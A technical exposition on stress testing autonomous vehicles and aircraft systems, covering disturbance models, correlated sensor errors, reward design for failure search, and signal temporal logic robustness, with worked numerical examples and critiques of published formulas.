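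A catalogue of known faults helps the tester notice which faults a test is missing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists several that adding a little random noise to each measurement does not reproduce: heat that shifts the calibration of a radar or lidar (a laser scanner), vibration that moves sensors relative to one another, timestamps that fall out of sync, and software crashes that cut off the data.

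### Where the probabilities come from

The quickest source of a disturbance model is expert judgement. Koren and colleagues set the variance of the pedestrian's sideways acceleration to 0.01 and the other five variances to 0.1. They chose the acceleration values so that the pedestrian would cross the street with some sideways movement, and did not fit them to recordings of pedestrians. They note that real behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. Judgement works where no data exist, and anyone can inspect and dispute the numbers. But unless the numbers are about right, the failures that the model rates as likely may be unlikely in practice.

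The relative sizes of the variances matter most here. Suppose two normally distributed disturbances with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ add up to cause a failure once their sum reaches $c$. The most likely failure minimises $x_1^2/\sigma_1^2 + x_2^2/\sigma_2^2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 = c$, which gives

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

If an expert guesses a sensor's standard deviation at twice its true value, the sensor's contribution relative to the other disturbance comes out four times too large. Engineers may then improve the sensor when the problem is elsewhere.

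A model learned from data avoids such guesses, at least for common behaviour. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a model fitted to radar records of American airspace. But failures tend to lie in the tails of the distribution, where records are scarce and the fitted curve is mostly extrapolation. If the true standard deviation in the ten-step drift were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability would be nearly eight times higher, although the most likely failure would still be ten disturbances of 1.5. Data also reflect the conditions in which they were collected. Lee and colleagues judge that pilots swerve suddenly towards another aircraft even less often than their model predicts, partly because real pilots get an early traffic alert that the simulation leaves out.

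The third option is to use the largest error that the sensor's specification allows as the noise model. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a self-driving truck, with errors that grow with distance. This approach avoids measuring the real sensor, whose errors may be skewed and specific to one hardware configuration, and the results apply to any sensor that meets the specification. Warner and colleagues argue that such a sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one because its errors are no larger. The argument is reasonable for errors that are independent from one step to the next, but it can fail badly for errors that persist across steps.

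### Errors that last longer than one step

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time. The density of a whole run is then the product of the densities at each step, which is convenient for a step-by-step search. But real errors often persist. For example, a radar knocked out of alignment reads too far left at every step until someone repairs it.

The ten-step drift shows how much correlation between disturbances affects the failure rate. With independent disturbances, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.16 and the system fails about once in 950,000 runs. If neighbouring disturbances instead have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step between them, the system fails about once in 600 runs. Each disturbance still has a standard deviation of 1, but the standard deviation of the sum rises to 5.1. If a single error is drawn at the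 start and repeated at all ten steps, the system fails once in 15 runs.

A persistent error half as large, with a standard deviation of 0.5, causes a failure in one run out of 740. A sensor with this error is twice as accurate at every step as the one with independent errors, but its system fails about 1,300 times as often. A specification that limits only the size of the error therefore doesn't put an upper bound on the risk.

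The system under test may also respond differently to independent errors than to a shared bias. Averaging 25 readings cuts independent error to a fifth but does not reduce a bias that all the readings share. A tracker that smooths its measurements will therefore look safer than it is if it is tested only with independent noise.

Assuming that errors are independent also makes these failures harder for the search to find. A constant error of 1.5 standard deviations over ten steps lowers the log density by 11.25 if the model treats it as ten independent errors, but by only 1.125 if the model treats it as one bias. Relative to an error-free run, the same event therefore looks about 25,000 times less likely under the independent model. The search has even more difficulty if it controls the errors through random seeds, because 100 independent errors all have the same sign with probability 2⁻⁹⁹.

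The remedy is to keep the *inputs* independent and let the simulator turn them into lasting errors. *CAPE* (2026), which evaluates controllers for simulated racing cars, models slow sensor drift as a random walk:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + v_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the bias and $v_t$ a small, independent normal disturbance. The search chooses $v_t$, and the bias becomes part of the simulator's state. A random walk spreads without limit, so for a bias that ought to stay bounded the tester can use $b_{t+1} = \varphi b_t + v_t$ with $\varphi$ slightly below 1. For $\varphi = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the bias settles at about seven times that of $v_t$. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines bounded bias with measurement noise and sudden jumps, which covers more of what perception software gets wrong than noise alone.

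### Time step, horizon and fewer inputs

Time steps must be short enough to detect the failure. At 11.2 metres per second, a car simulated in one-second steps could pass through a pedestrian between two collision checks. Shorter steps, however, require more disturbances and more simulation. The simulation must also run long enough for slow failures to develop, or the search will miss them. Lee and colleagues used one-second steps and a limit of 50 steps for encounters in which the aircraft typically came closest after 36 to 50 seconds.

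Changing the time step also changes the disturbance model, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the simulator draws a new value every $\Delta t$ seconds. After $D$ seconds, the change in speed has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{D\,\Delta t}.$$

If a pedestrian's acceleration noise is drawn independently at each time step with standard deviation $\sigma$, the resulting change in velocity over $D$ seconds has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{D\,\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length. With $\sigma = 1$ metre per second squared and $D = 10$ seconds, this is 1 metre per second for steps of 0.1 seconds but only 0.32 for steps of 0.01 seconds. Refining the simulation this way without adjusting $\sigma$ therefore makes the pedestrian's velocity vary much less. Multiplying $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{10}$ restores the original spread.

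The disturbances needn't change as often as the simulator updates. Holding each value for ten steps cuts the crosswalk's 600 inputs to 60. Testers of control systems often describe a whole signal by a few *control points*, and the program interpolates between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses seven points for the throttle and three for the brake of a simulated automatic transmission. The tester also has to choose the range of values and the form of interpolation. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) allows stepwise, linear or smooth cubic interpolation.

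A signal defined by too few points cannot produce any failure that needs a quick reversal. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) starts with constant signals and adds points during the search. Each new point adds two numbers, its time and its value. EpiTESTER, one of the methods that Song and colleagues reviewed, keeps all the parameters but temporarily silences those that seem to matter least.

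Waypoints work well as disturbances when testing ships. Earlier maritime stress tests set the other ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, which often produced jerky courses or a ship that kept steering straight at its target. Sitorus and colleagues instead search over at most five waypoints for each of two ships, with each waypoint defined by an angle of up to 30 degrees and a distance. The search makes its next choice when a ship nears its current waypoint, however long that takes. Although it chooses at most 20 numbers per run, the search caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations.

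Reducing the number of inputs by interpolation changes the probabilities, because neighbouring values then move together. Suppose the ten disturbances in the drift lie on a straight line between two standard normal end points, $a$ and $b$. Their sum is $5(a+b)$, with a standard deviation of 7.07, and the system fails in 1.7% of runs. The most likely failure is still ten disturbances of 1.5, so a search over two inputs finds the same failure as a search over ten, but the failure probability is about 16,000 times too high. Control points can therefore be used to find a failure, but the tester should use the full model to estimate its probability.

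### Why "most likely" depends on the units

If $x$ is an error in metres and $y = 100x$ is the same error in centimetres, the two densities are related by

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{100}.$$

The change of units lowers the log density by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ for every disturbance at every step. Runs of equal length keep their ranking because they all lose the same amount, but runs usually stop when the system fails, so their lengths differ.

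In this example, each step has a single position error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Run A fails after 10 steps with an error of 15 centimetres at each step, and run B fails after 20 steps with an error of 5 centimetres at each.

| | Run A (10 steps) | Run B (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Log density, errors in metres | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| Log density, errors in centimetres | −43.5 | −66.9 |

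Failure B appears more likely than A when lengths are in metres, but less likely when they are in centimetres. The comparison is meaningless in either unit because one density is per unit of length to the tenth power and the other is per unit of length to the twentieth, so comparing them is like comparing a length with an area.

Changing the units of a disturbance can reverse the order of published probability densities when the runs differ in length. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a near-collision after 36 seconds and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for another after 48 seconds. If even one continuous disturbance per step were recorded in feet instead of yards, the second density would shrink about 530,000 times more than the first, making it the smaller of the two. Warner and colleagues point out that their totals for random simulation cover the whole run while those for the other methods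 stop at the collision, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

The same effect can distort a search while it runs. Sitorus and colleagues explain the standard reward by noting that likely disturbances have probabilities close to one and hence logarithms close to zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to densities, which have no upper limit. With the crosswalk variances given earlier, an uneventful step has a log density of about +2.5. A search rewarded with the plain log density could therefore gain about 25 by delaying the collision for ten such steps, enough to offset the penalty for a disturbance of seven standard deviations. With wide distributions, the log density is negative even for uneventful steps, so the search gains by making the system fail sooner.

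The tester can fix this in two ways, which rank runs A and B differently. The first is to extend every run to the same length by giving the unused steps their most likely value. B then has the higher density in any unit, because its errors lower the log density by only 2.5, compared with 11.25 for A's. The second is to divide the values into bins and compute real probabilities. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) recommends a meaningful division of this kind for the same difficulty in statistics. The probability that a random run falls within half a centimetre of A at all ten steps is about $e^{-43}$, compared with $e^{-67}$ for B at all twenty of its steps, so B now ranks lower because it has ten more values to match. Extending the runs is closer to what an engineer wants to know, because it compares how extreme the errors are rather than how likely they are to recur to the centimetre.

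Even with a common unit and a common length, a nonlinear change of variables can change which failure is most likely. Suppose the disturbance is another driver's reaction time, with a median of one second and a logarithm that is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The tester finds one failure at 0.4 seconds, where the other driver brakes so promptly that the car under test runs into them, and another at 2.2 seconds, where they brake too late and hit the car under test. Measured in seconds, the densities are 0.37 and 0.10, so the quick reaction is the most likely failure. If the tester uses the logarithm of seconds instead, the densities are 0.15 and 0.23, and the slow reaction is the most likely failure. The probability of any range of reaction times is the same in both descriptions, so the overall failure probability doesn't change.

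Statisticians know that picking the value with the highest probability density is flawed because the result depends on the coordinates used. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) shows that cubing a model's parameters, or taking their reciprocals, changes which setting has the highest density. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* proposes measuring density against a volume that is the same in all coordinates. A tester whose disturbances mix accelerations, delays and wind speeds would first have to justify a choice of volume.

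### The Mahalanobis distance

A common substitute for the log density is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which says how far a disturbance lies from the mean in units of its own spread:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of disturbances at one step, $\mu$ is its mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each disturbance varies and how they vary together. If they are independent, $M^2$ is simply the sum of $((x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i)^2$. For a normal distribution with $n$ disturbances per step,

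$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M(x)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left((2\pi)^n \det\Sigma\right).$$

Only the second term depends on the units, so dropping it makes the score the same in metres and centimetres. It also gives a step whose disturbance equals the mean a score of zero, so adding such steps to a run doesn't improve its score. Sitorus and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting the log density's peak value, which also works for distributions that aren't normal.

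The choice of penalty formula matters because only $M^2$ is proportional to what remains of the log density. Koren and colleagues penalised each step by $\log(1+M)$, while Koren and Kochenderfer used $M$. The ten-step drift illustrates how these choices affect the two failures considered at the start: ten disturbances of 1.5 and a single jump of 15.

| Penalty, summed over the run | Ten disturbances of 1.5 | One jump of 15 |
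|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ | 11.25 | 112.5 |
| $M$ | 15 | 15 |
| $\log(1+M)$ | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The two failures score equally with $M$, but with $\log(1+M)$ the search ranks the jump higher, although its probability density is about 10⁴⁴ times lower. In their later account of the method, Koren and colleagues recommend a penalty proportional to the log-probability, but still list plain $M$ for the crosswalk.

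*A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses the squared distance to judge how plausible a financial crisis scenario is, and notes that it suits elliptical distributions, such as the normal and Student's t. It can mislead for other distributions. For example, pedestrians at a kerb mostly either wait or walk, so their average speed is a slow shuffle, which gets a distance of zero although hardly anyone moves that way. A nonlinear change of variables can also change which of two disturbances is rated more plausible. The reaction times of 0.4 and 2.2 seconds lie 1.2 and 1.8 standard deviations from the mean in seconds, but 1.8 and 1.6 in logarithms, which makes 2.2 seconds the more plausible of the two.

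A small distance can also be mistaken for a high risk. For normal disturbances, $M^2$ summed over a run follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the share of random runs at least as extreme as a given failure. The most likely failure of the drift has a total of 22.5. About 1.3% of random runs reach that total, but only about one random run in 950,000 fails, because the errors partly cancel in nearly all the other runs that reach it.

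## Writing the reward for a failure event

Besides a disturbance model, a search needs a single number to score each run. In adaptive stress testing, this number is the *return*, the sum of the rewards collected over the run. If the reward is badly written, even a good search algorithm will produce runs that never fail, or the same useless failure repeatedly.

### The three terms

For a simulator in state $s$ and a disturbance $x$, Lee and colleagues define the reward as

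$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The *event reward* $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, and $d$ is the miss distance. The third term is the log-likelihood of the disturbance, added at every step before the end. Lee and colleagues weight later and earlier rewards equally, unlike many reinforcement learning methods. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues trained their neural network with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. An unlikely disturbance at step 100 is then penalized only 37% as much as the same disturbance at step 1, so the network can get a higher total reward by delaying unlikely disturbances until late in the run.

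In the crosswalk reward, by contrast, a collision scores 0, and a run without one loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Adding the same constant to every run's score doesn't change their ranking, so a penalty of 10,000 for not failing ranks runs the same way as a reward of 10,000 for failing.

Anyone implementing a published formula should check the sign of the likelihood term. The general formula of Koren and colleagues subtracts a term that they recommend making proportional to the log-probability, and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the reward as minus the log-probability. Taken literally, both formulas reward unlikely disturbances, the opposite of what the surrounding text describes. In a correct implementation, no disturbance receives a larger reward than the most likely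 one.

If the failure flag describes the state after the disturbance, as in the same two papers, a reward of 0 for a failure leaves the disturbance that caused it unpenalized. In the ten-step drift, nine zeros followed by a jump of 15 would get a perfect score. With this convention, the reward should also contain the likelihood term at every step, even the last, in addition to the terminal term.

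### Why the highest return belongs to the most likely failure

Write $L(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the log-likelihood of a whole run. Its return is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} L(x) + R_E & \text{if } x \in F \\ L(x) - d(x) & \text{if } x \notin F. \end{cases}$$

All failing runs receive the same $R_E$, so the failing run with the highest return is the one with the highest $L$. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the run with the highest sum of log densities also has the highest product of densities, which makes it the most likely failure. It remains to ensure that this run beats every run that doesn't fail, which requires

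$$R_E > \max_{x \notin F}\,[L(x) - d(x)] - \max_{x \in F} L(x).$$

The last line of Lee and colleagues' derivation is wrong. It replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of densities while leaving $R_E$ and $d$ unchanged, and cites the convexity of the logarithm as justification. The logarithm is concave, and neither convexity nor concavity would justify the step. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the products alone, but can change the order once other terms are added. Their conclusion still holds because they also require the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ to be "sufficiently large", and the inequality above gives the required size.

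The tester can't evaluate the right-hand side in advance, because it contains the likelihood of the failure that the search is looking for. But any failure $x_f$ already found gives a safe value. If $L$ is measured relative to a run without noise, $L$ is at most zero for every run, so an event reward larger than $-L(x_f)$ is enough. In the drift, ten disturbances of 2 have a relative log-likelihood of −20, so any event reward above 20 is large enough.

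A tester who has not yet found a failure can set a huge penalty for runs without one, but this skews the search if it draws its disturbances from a distribution, as the crosswalk network did. Reinforcement learning maximises the *expected* return, so a huge penalty pushes the distribution past the edge of the failure region, where fewer draws miss it. Suppose a search on the drift chooses the mean of each disturbance, the draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a run without a failure receives a penalty of 10,000. The best mean is then about 1.63 instead of 1.5, and a run at that mean has about one-eighth the probability density of the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues' tree search records the best single run it has seen, which would reduce this gap.

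### A near miss that outscores a failure

Moss and colleagues report that testers generally set the event reward to 0. In the drift, that choice makes a run without a failure the best run.

For a given sum $S$ of the ten disturbances, the most likely run has ten equal disturbances and a log-likelihood of $-S^2/20$ relative to a run without noise. If the run doesn't fail, the reward also subtracts the miss distance, $15 - S$. The return is then $-S^2/20 - (15 - S)$, which is highest at $S = 10$.

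| Each disturbance | Sum | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Return, $R_E = 0$ | Return, $R_E = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| 1.25 | 12.5 | −7.81 | 2.5 | −10.31 | −10.31 |
| Just above 1.5 | 15 | −11.25 | 0 | −11.25 | −9.25 |

With no event reward, the best run stops five short of failure and scores −10, while the highest-scoring failure gets −11.25. A perfect search would therefore return the near miss, and the tester might conclude that the system is safe. Any event reward above 1.25 makes the failure score higher than the near miss.

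Using densities instead of their logarithms, as the faulty last line of the derivation does, would hide this problem. No run of the drift has a density above about 0.0001, so the miss distance would outweigh the density in nearly every comparison. A failure would then score higher than any run that misses by more than about a billionth, even without an event reward.

The size of the event reward needed also depends on the weight $w$ given to the miss distance. The same calculation with a penalty of $w(15 - S)$ gives

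$$R_E > 5\,(1.5 - w)^2 \quad \text{for } w < 1.5.$$

Without a miss-distance term ($w = 0$), the event reward has to exceed 11.25. At a weight of 1.5 or more, any positive event reward is enough. The weight depends on the unit of distance, since a distance recorded in centimetres counts a hundred times as much as the same distance in metres.

Even a very large event reward may not help the search find a failure, because it doesn't change the returns of runs that don't fail. A search that improves its runs by small changes will stop at a sum of 10, where every small change lowers the return. A miss-distance weight above 1.5 prevents this, because the return then rises all the way to the threshold. The crosswalk study uses 1,000 points per metre for this purpose. The tester therefore has to set both an event reward that ranks failures first and a miss-distance weight that guides the search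 to them.

### Searching without a miss distance

If no miss distance is available, Lee and colleagues suggest a large constant penalty for every run that doesn't fail. This ranks runs correctly, but Koren and Kochenderfer point out that the likelihood term may then lead the search away from failures. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, each of which reduces the reward. Until the search has found a failure, it has no evidence that such disturbances can lead to a higher total reward.

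In the drift example, the best-scoring run without a failure is the one in which all ten disturbances are zero. A search that learns from its early runs will therefore make its disturbances smaller. If it halves their standard deviation, the probability of failure per run falls from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻²¹, so the search is far less likely to find a failure than random simulation.

One solution is to ignore likelihood until a run fails. The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a cost to minimise that equals the safety cost $c(x)$ for a run without a failure and $-p(x)$ for a run with one. This piecewise cost rules out the near-miss trap, because likelihood can't compensate for not failing. But when there is no miss distance, all runs without a failure have the same cost, so nothing steers the search away from unlikely disturbances. A Stanford AI Lab post calls the piecewise cost the ideal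 form but adds that the blended cost $c(x) - \lambda p(x)$ may be easier to optimise in practice. Blending brings back the trade-off between likelihood and failure, so $\lambda$ needs to be chosen as carefully as the event reward. Koren and Kochenderfer instead kept the constant penalty and changed the search algorithm.

### Choosing a miss distance when the state is hidden

A tester can still use a miss distance when the state is hidden. The simulator can return that one number without revealing the state, or the tester can compute it from the system's output, as Moss and colleagues did. But some failures have no natural distance. For example, a program either crashes or doesn't, and its outputs may give no warning. Koren and Kochenderfer acknowledge that constructing a useful measure may be infeasible.

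A distance-based reward depends on when the distance is measured. Koren and colleagues use the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. Suppose a car misses a pedestrian by half a metre and drives on for three seconds at 11.2 metres per second. It ends the run more than 30 metres away, so it scores far worse than a car that stopped safely 3 metres short. The distance of closest approach, which Lee and colleagues used for aircraft, ranks these two runs correctly, and the simulator only has to store the smallest distance so far.

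The measure should also match the shape of the failure event. Lee and colleagues' failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, but they measure miss distance in a straight line. Two aircraft separated by 450 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically are 459 feet apart, and this counts as a failure. If one aircraft is 150 feet directly above the other, they are much closer, but this isn't a failure. A search guided by straight-line distance may therefore keep trying to place one aircraft directly above the other when a small vertical change in a wider pass would have caused a failure.

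Koren and colleagues also allow a guiding term at every step, which gives the search feedback before the run ends. Rewarding the reduction in distance between the pedestrian and the car at each step is safer than rewarding closeness, which the pedestrian could collect indefinitely by walking alongside the car. The reductions add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so walking back and forth earns no net reward.

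Lee and colleagues don't distinguish between mild and severe failures. Moss and colleagues wanted severe ones, so they scored a run without a failure as $\log p - d$ and multiplied the same quantity by 100 if the run failed. If that quantity is negative, the multiplication penalizes the failure instead of rewarding it. In the drift, the most likely failure has a log density of −20.4 and would score −2,044, while a run of ten zeros, which doesn't fail, would score −24. Moss and colleagues caution that their reward may not suit other problems. Adding a severity bonus avoids the sign problem, but the highest-scoring run may then not be the most likely failure.

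### Robustness: a miss distance from a formula

Many safety requirements involve several quantities and time limits, and a miss distance written by hand for such a requirement can easily be wrong. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements on real-valued quantities that change over time. Besides "not", "and" and "or", it has operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until", which can be limited to a time interval. Each requirement has a *robustness* $\rho$, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, with a magnitude equal to the margin.

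The definition builds up from the parts of the formula. For a condition $f > 0$, the robustness at time $t$ is the value of $f$ at that time. The other rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
\rho(\Box_I\,\varphi, t) &= \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
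\rho(\Diamond_I\,\varphi, t) &= \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t').
\end{aligned}$$

The robustness of an "and" formula is the minimum of its parts' robustness, because the formula is only as secure as its weaker part. "Always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. For "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", the value at each possible time for $\psi$ is the smaller of $\psi$'s robustness at that time and $\varphi$'s lowest robustness up to then. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values.

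The survey by Corso and colleagues writes the aircraft requirement as

$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The two conditions inside the brackets have robustness $500 - d_h$ and $100 - d_v$. "And" takes the smaller of these, "not" reverses the sign and turns the minimum into a maximum, and "always" takes the lowest value over the encounter:

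$$\rho = \min_t \,\max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Consider an encounter with three recorded moments.

| Horizontal separation | Vertical separation | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 50 ft | 1,500 | −50 | 1,500 |
| 600 ft | 130 ft | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 300 ft | 180 ft | −200 | 80 | 80 |

The robustness is 80, so the aircraft avoided a near mid-air collision by 80 feet of altitude. The formula also ranks the two earlier pairs correctly, giving −10 for the pair separated by 450 and 90 feet and +50 for the stacked pair.

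Most falsification tools search for the run with the lowest robustness, which Lee and colleagues call the main difference from their own method. In the drift, this is the run that exceeds 15 by the most, however unlikely it is. A tester who wants the most likely failure can use $\max(0, \rho)$ as the miss distance and leave the other reward terms unchanged.

### When one variable hides another

Minimum and maximum may compare quantities on different scales, so one quantity can mask changes in another. As long as two aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the aircraft formula gives at least 2,500, and the search isn't rewarded for bringing them to the same altitude. Dividing each separation by its own limit, which gives $\max(d_h/500,\, d_v/100) - 1$, makes the scales comparable without changing which events count as failures, but it only reduces the masking.

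In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) measured how much this *scale problem* matters. One of their requirements limits a simulated car's speed and engine revolutions per minute. They multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which leaves the requirement unchanged, and ran the falsification tool Breach 30 times on each version. For two settings of the speed limit, Breach found a violation in all 30 trials when the factor was 0.01 and in none when it was 10 or 1,000. With the original units, it found one in 15 trials for one setting and 7 for the other.

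The usual advice is to normalise the variables, but according to the survey this requires knowing their ranges. In this experiment, multiplying the speed by 10 put it on roughly the same scale as the engine's revolutions but reduced Breach's average over five settings of the limit from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. Once the scales matched, the minimum kept directing the search towards the engine limit, which can't be broken in this model.

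Zhang and colleagues keep the two margins separate and treat the choice of which condition to attack as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The method scores each condition by how far the search has reduced its robustness so far, as a fraction of the first value observed. This fraction has no units, so rescaling doesn't affect it. At the scale where Breach averaged 0.4 successes, the version of their method that did better overall averaged 27.6. If the requirement joins its conditions by "or", a failure has to break both at once, so the method measures each condition only at moments when the other is already broken. The method handles two conditions, and they left longer formulas to future work.

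### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Robustness depends on a single condition at a single moment, the one that determines the final minimum or maximum. Small changes anywhere else have no effect on the score, and when a different moment takes over, the slope changes abruptly. A common remedy is to replace the maximum of $m$ numbers, $a_1$ to $a_m$, with the smooth function

$$\frac{\ln\big(e^{\beta a_1} + e^{\beta a_2} + \cdots + e^{\beta a_m}\big)}{\beta}.$$

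To compute a smooth minimum, the tester negates every number, applies the same function and negates the result. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) gives an error bound of $\ln(m)/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the approximation more accurate but less smooth. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice of starting with a smooth version and sharpening it as the optimisation proceeds.

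The error can change whether a run counts as a failure. Suppose an aircraft encounter has 50 time steps and $\beta$ is 1 per foot. The smooth maximum of the two separations may be up to 0.7 feet too high, and the smooth minimum over time up to 3.9 feet too low. A run with a smoothed score of +0.5 may therefore have failed, and a run with a score of −3 may not have. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses approximations that never exceed the true value, so a positive score guarantees that the run meets the requirement. This helps a designer who wants a safe controller, but a tester needs to know that runs with negative scores failed, and can check by computing the exact robustness of each reported failure.

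Smoothing helps less in black-box testing than in design. It provides the slope of the score with respect to the simulated trajectory, but the tester still doesn't know how a disturbance changes that trajectory. A score that depends on more than one moment may help. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) identifies standard robustness's reliance on a single part of the formula as its main shortcoming and uses averages instead. But for a collision, averaging can dilute the one dangerous second in a long, uneventful run.

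*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* keeps the exact robustness and gives the search more information. A language model proposes each new input after receiving the signal names, the previous scores, and the output values at the moment that determined each score. The method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six of them, it typically found a violation in its first simulation, before it had any score to learn from, which suggests that the signal names alone can help a lot. A tester whose signals have uninformative names would lose that advantage.

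### The pedestrian who walks into a stopped car

A correct reward can still produce useless failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk one behind the other, with a pedestrian on each side. A failure occurred if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. With the standard reward, a tree search returned the 25 failures requested, and in all of them the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

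The search worked as specified, since the failure event included contact with a stationary car and nothing in the disturbance model made pedestrians avoid cars. The simplest fix would be to change one of these, for example by counting a collision only if the car is moving. But such a rule can exclude real faults, such as a car that stops in the middle of the crosswalk, and the search may just find another unavoidable collision in which the car is rolling at walking pace.

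Another repair is to penalise other road users for breaking traffic rules. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a 2019 method by Qin and others that does this to make adversarial drivers follow the law. Subtracting a penalty $c$ from the log-likelihood is the same as dividing the density by $e^c$, so a penalty of 5 treats a rule-breaking run as about 150 times less likely than the disturbance model does. If real pedestrians rarely walk into cars, it is better to correct the disturbance model, where engineers can check the probability against data. If pedestrians often cross against the light, the penalty steers the search away from failures that will happen on the road.

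### Rewarding the search for blame

The 2019 study by Corso and colleagues takes account of who caused the collision. It uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a safe distance from the cars' speeds, reaction times and braking. For a car travelling at speed $v$ towards someone with no speed along the road, it is

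$$d_{\text{safe}} = v r + \tfrac{1}{2} a r^2 + \frac{(v + a r)^2}{2b},$$

where $r$ is the reaction time, $a$ the greatest acceleration during that time and $b$ the braking required afterwards. Once two road users are too close both along and across the road, each has to respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as $b$. A car that doesn't is behaving improperly at that time step.

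The modified reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. For runs without a failure, the reward replaces the miss distance with the fraction of the run in which the car behaved improperly. The printed formula subtracts this fraction, which penalises the misbehaviour that the search is meant to find, so the minus sign is another one to check before copying.

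Corso and colleagues trained a search with each reward on a scenario with one car and one pedestrian, then drew 1,000 runs from each search and kept the collisions. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, a fault that engineers can work on.

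The verdict depends on parameters the tester sets. Corso and colleagues used a reaction time of zero, because their simulated car has no built-in delay, and required braking of 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 11.2 metres per second, the safe distance is then 9.1 metres. A reaction time of half a second, with their acceleration limit of 0.1 times gravity, would raise it to 15.7 metres. They warn industrial users to choose these values carefully, because the values affect which failures the search finds.

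RSS also assesses a car's behaviour only once the situation is dangerous. In another of their examples, a pedestrian hits the front corner of a car that is braking hard, and the rules classify the car's behaviour as proper at every step. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing someone approach the road. The crosswalk software's known flaw, ignoring people until they step off the kerb, is this kind of mistake, and a reward based on RSS could filter out the collisions that reveal it. The blame fraction is a weak guide for the same reason, since it is zero for every run in which no danger arises.

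Testers could avoid these risks by searching with the standard reward and assigning blame afterwards. In the two-car scenario, however, they would have had to discard all 25 failures.

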